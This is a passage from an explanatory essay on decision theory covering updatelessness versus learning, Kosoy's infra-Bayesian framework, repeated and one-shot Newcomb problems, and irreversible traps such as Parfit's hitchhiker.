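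Eventual Learning has a drawback, which Demski raises through an imaginary critic. An agent that knows it will eventually update has an incentive to rebuild itself now so that it won't. Demski answers that nobody has proved that a fully updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either, and that an agent with a foolish enough starting point might have good reason to become less updateless. He doesn't insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He leaves open whether any initial credences would let a standard updateless agent learn about a wide range of problems, including counterfactual muggings, and then solve them.

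*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* makes the related complaint that an agent that is also updateless about logic may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. It proposes that an agent should succeed in Newcomb-like problems only insofar as it anticipated them. This standard depends on what the agent expected, not on how the problem is built. An agent that had heard about the transparent boxes beforehand could be blamed for not committing to one-boxing, even if the predictor was infallible, while an agent that came across them unprepared could not.

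In a December 2025 comment on Demski's post, Kosoy agreed that an agent can't be perfectly updateless and also learn. Learning means eventually moving to something like updated beliefs, which an agent can't do if its choices forever depend on a world that didn't happen. She thinks agents should rely on their initial beliefs about physics but learn about logic. Such an agent could keep treating a coin as having had an even chance of landing heads, but would eventually accept a digit of π as settled. She believes her formal version of this position implies something like Eventual Learning, but says this still needs to be proved.

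### The objection that the agent chooses only once

Nozick's agent meets the predictor only once, so a philosopher can accept everything that learning theorists prove about repeated games and still say that they haven't addressed Nozick's problem. Somebody asked Kosoy why she concentrates on repetition, given that much of the interest in theories such as FDT comes from their advice in one-shot games.

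Repetition can change which choice is right under CDT. If the predictor relies on the agent's record, one-boxing today helps to fill the box tomorrow, so a follower of CDT will approve of it. Kosoy suspects that two-boxing would feel much less sensible if the experiment took place every day and people left with far more money whenever they one-boxed. That may be true, but the feeling could partly reflect this influence on later predictions. If the choices have no such influence, a causal theorist will say that each day's box was already full or empty, so one-boxing is a mistake however often it is repeated.

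Kosoy first replies that an agent must get its beliefs about the predictor from somewhere, and that repeating the game is the simplest way to let it collect evidence. The agent could instead meet many different situations, gradually learn from them what kind of world it lives in, and face Newcomb's problem only once, at the end. Demski makes a similar point about the background that storytellers often supply, such as a long and well-documented record of correct predictions. Without these details, which people usually treat as decoration, it is hard to see why anyone would believe in the predictor.

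This answers the objection that learning is irrelevant to a single choice. It doesn't show that two-boxing is wrong, because a two-boxer can agree about how the agent acquired its beliefs and still disagree about how it should act on them.

The second reply treats reasoning itself as a series of trials. Kosoy credits Demski with the thesis that all games are repeated games in "logical time", the order in which an agent works things out. Before an agent faces the real boxes, it can imagine the game many times with different policies and see which ones do well. Kosoy has proposed a framework in which one part of a learner learns from thought experiments and the other acts on the first part's recommendations in the physical world. The amount of computing available for thought experiments then corresponds to the number of rounds in a repeated game.

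A thought experiment can show what follows from a model of the predictor, but not whether the model is right. An agent that imagines the money is in the box whatever it decides will learn from that imagined scenario to take both boxes. Kosoy identifies a closely related problem as a major challenge. An agent may have to learn what source code means solely from a single interaction with each of many other agents whose code it can read. She says she has only vague ideas about this problem but believes a solution exists.

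Some of these replies have more mathematical support than others. The proof that infra-Bayesian learners reach the best reward applies to repeated problems. There are also general results about how fast such agents can learn. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, with Appel as first author, extends an existing theory of regret bounds to the infra-Bayesian setting, though the new bounds are somewhat looser. In the announcement, Kosoy calls the existing theory the most general one known.

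Less is certain when the other party is also a learner. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used for the exact copy, a player can guarantee itself $1,000 a round by defecting. The basic infra-Bayesian guarantee covers only that amount, although mutual cooperation would bring $1,000,000. Kosoy has since described a method, "infra-Bayesian haggling", that she says leads such agents to outcomes that can't be improved for one player without harming another. She hasn't written out the full proof, and the claim rests on assumptions about the learning algorithm that she calls plausible but not yet fully understood. She expects the same conclusions to carry over, through thought experiments, to single games, the version philosophers discuss, but there is no theorem for these yet.

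### Mistakes that can't be undone

All these guarantees assume that a learner can recover from its mistakes. Several Newcomb-like problems contain traps, where a single mistake is final. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveler who would refuse to pay the driver usually dies in the desert the first time. In the psychopath button problem, Paul can't learn by trial and error whether he is a psychopath, because if he is one, pressing the button kills him.

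A learner that explores at random is in danger wherever such traps exist. If it has a 1% chance of trying a lethal act each round, it has a more than 99% chance of killing itself within 500 rounds. A learner that never explores avoids this danger but may miss something valuable. Suppose an untested act either causes a permanent loss worth $1,000,000 or brings $1,000 a day for 1,000 days. Trying it is worthwhile on average if the agent's credence in the loss is below 50%. An agent that starts at 60% won't try the act, so it will never get the evidence that could have corrected it.

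When the world may contain traps, the agent has to rely on the beliefs it started with, which learning was supposed to make unnecessary. In a December 2025 comment, Kosoy compared this to the conflict between learning and updatelessness, since being prudent about traps also keeps an agent from discovering every opportunity. Demski notes that learning theorists often assume the world contains no traps, although nobody believes this, because they could prove very little otherwise. He suggests that it may be just as reasonable to study updateless agents by assuming that worlds that never happened have only a limited influence on their choices.

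Evidence about other people can help with some traps. For example, a traveler who hears what happened to earlier travelers can learn to keep her promise without first dying in the desert. Kosoy hopes thought experiments will help with other traps by letting the reasoning part of an agent learn how to handle them before the acting part meets one. But the traveler's thought experiments depend on her own model of drivers, and if that model is wrong, she may have only one chance to find out.
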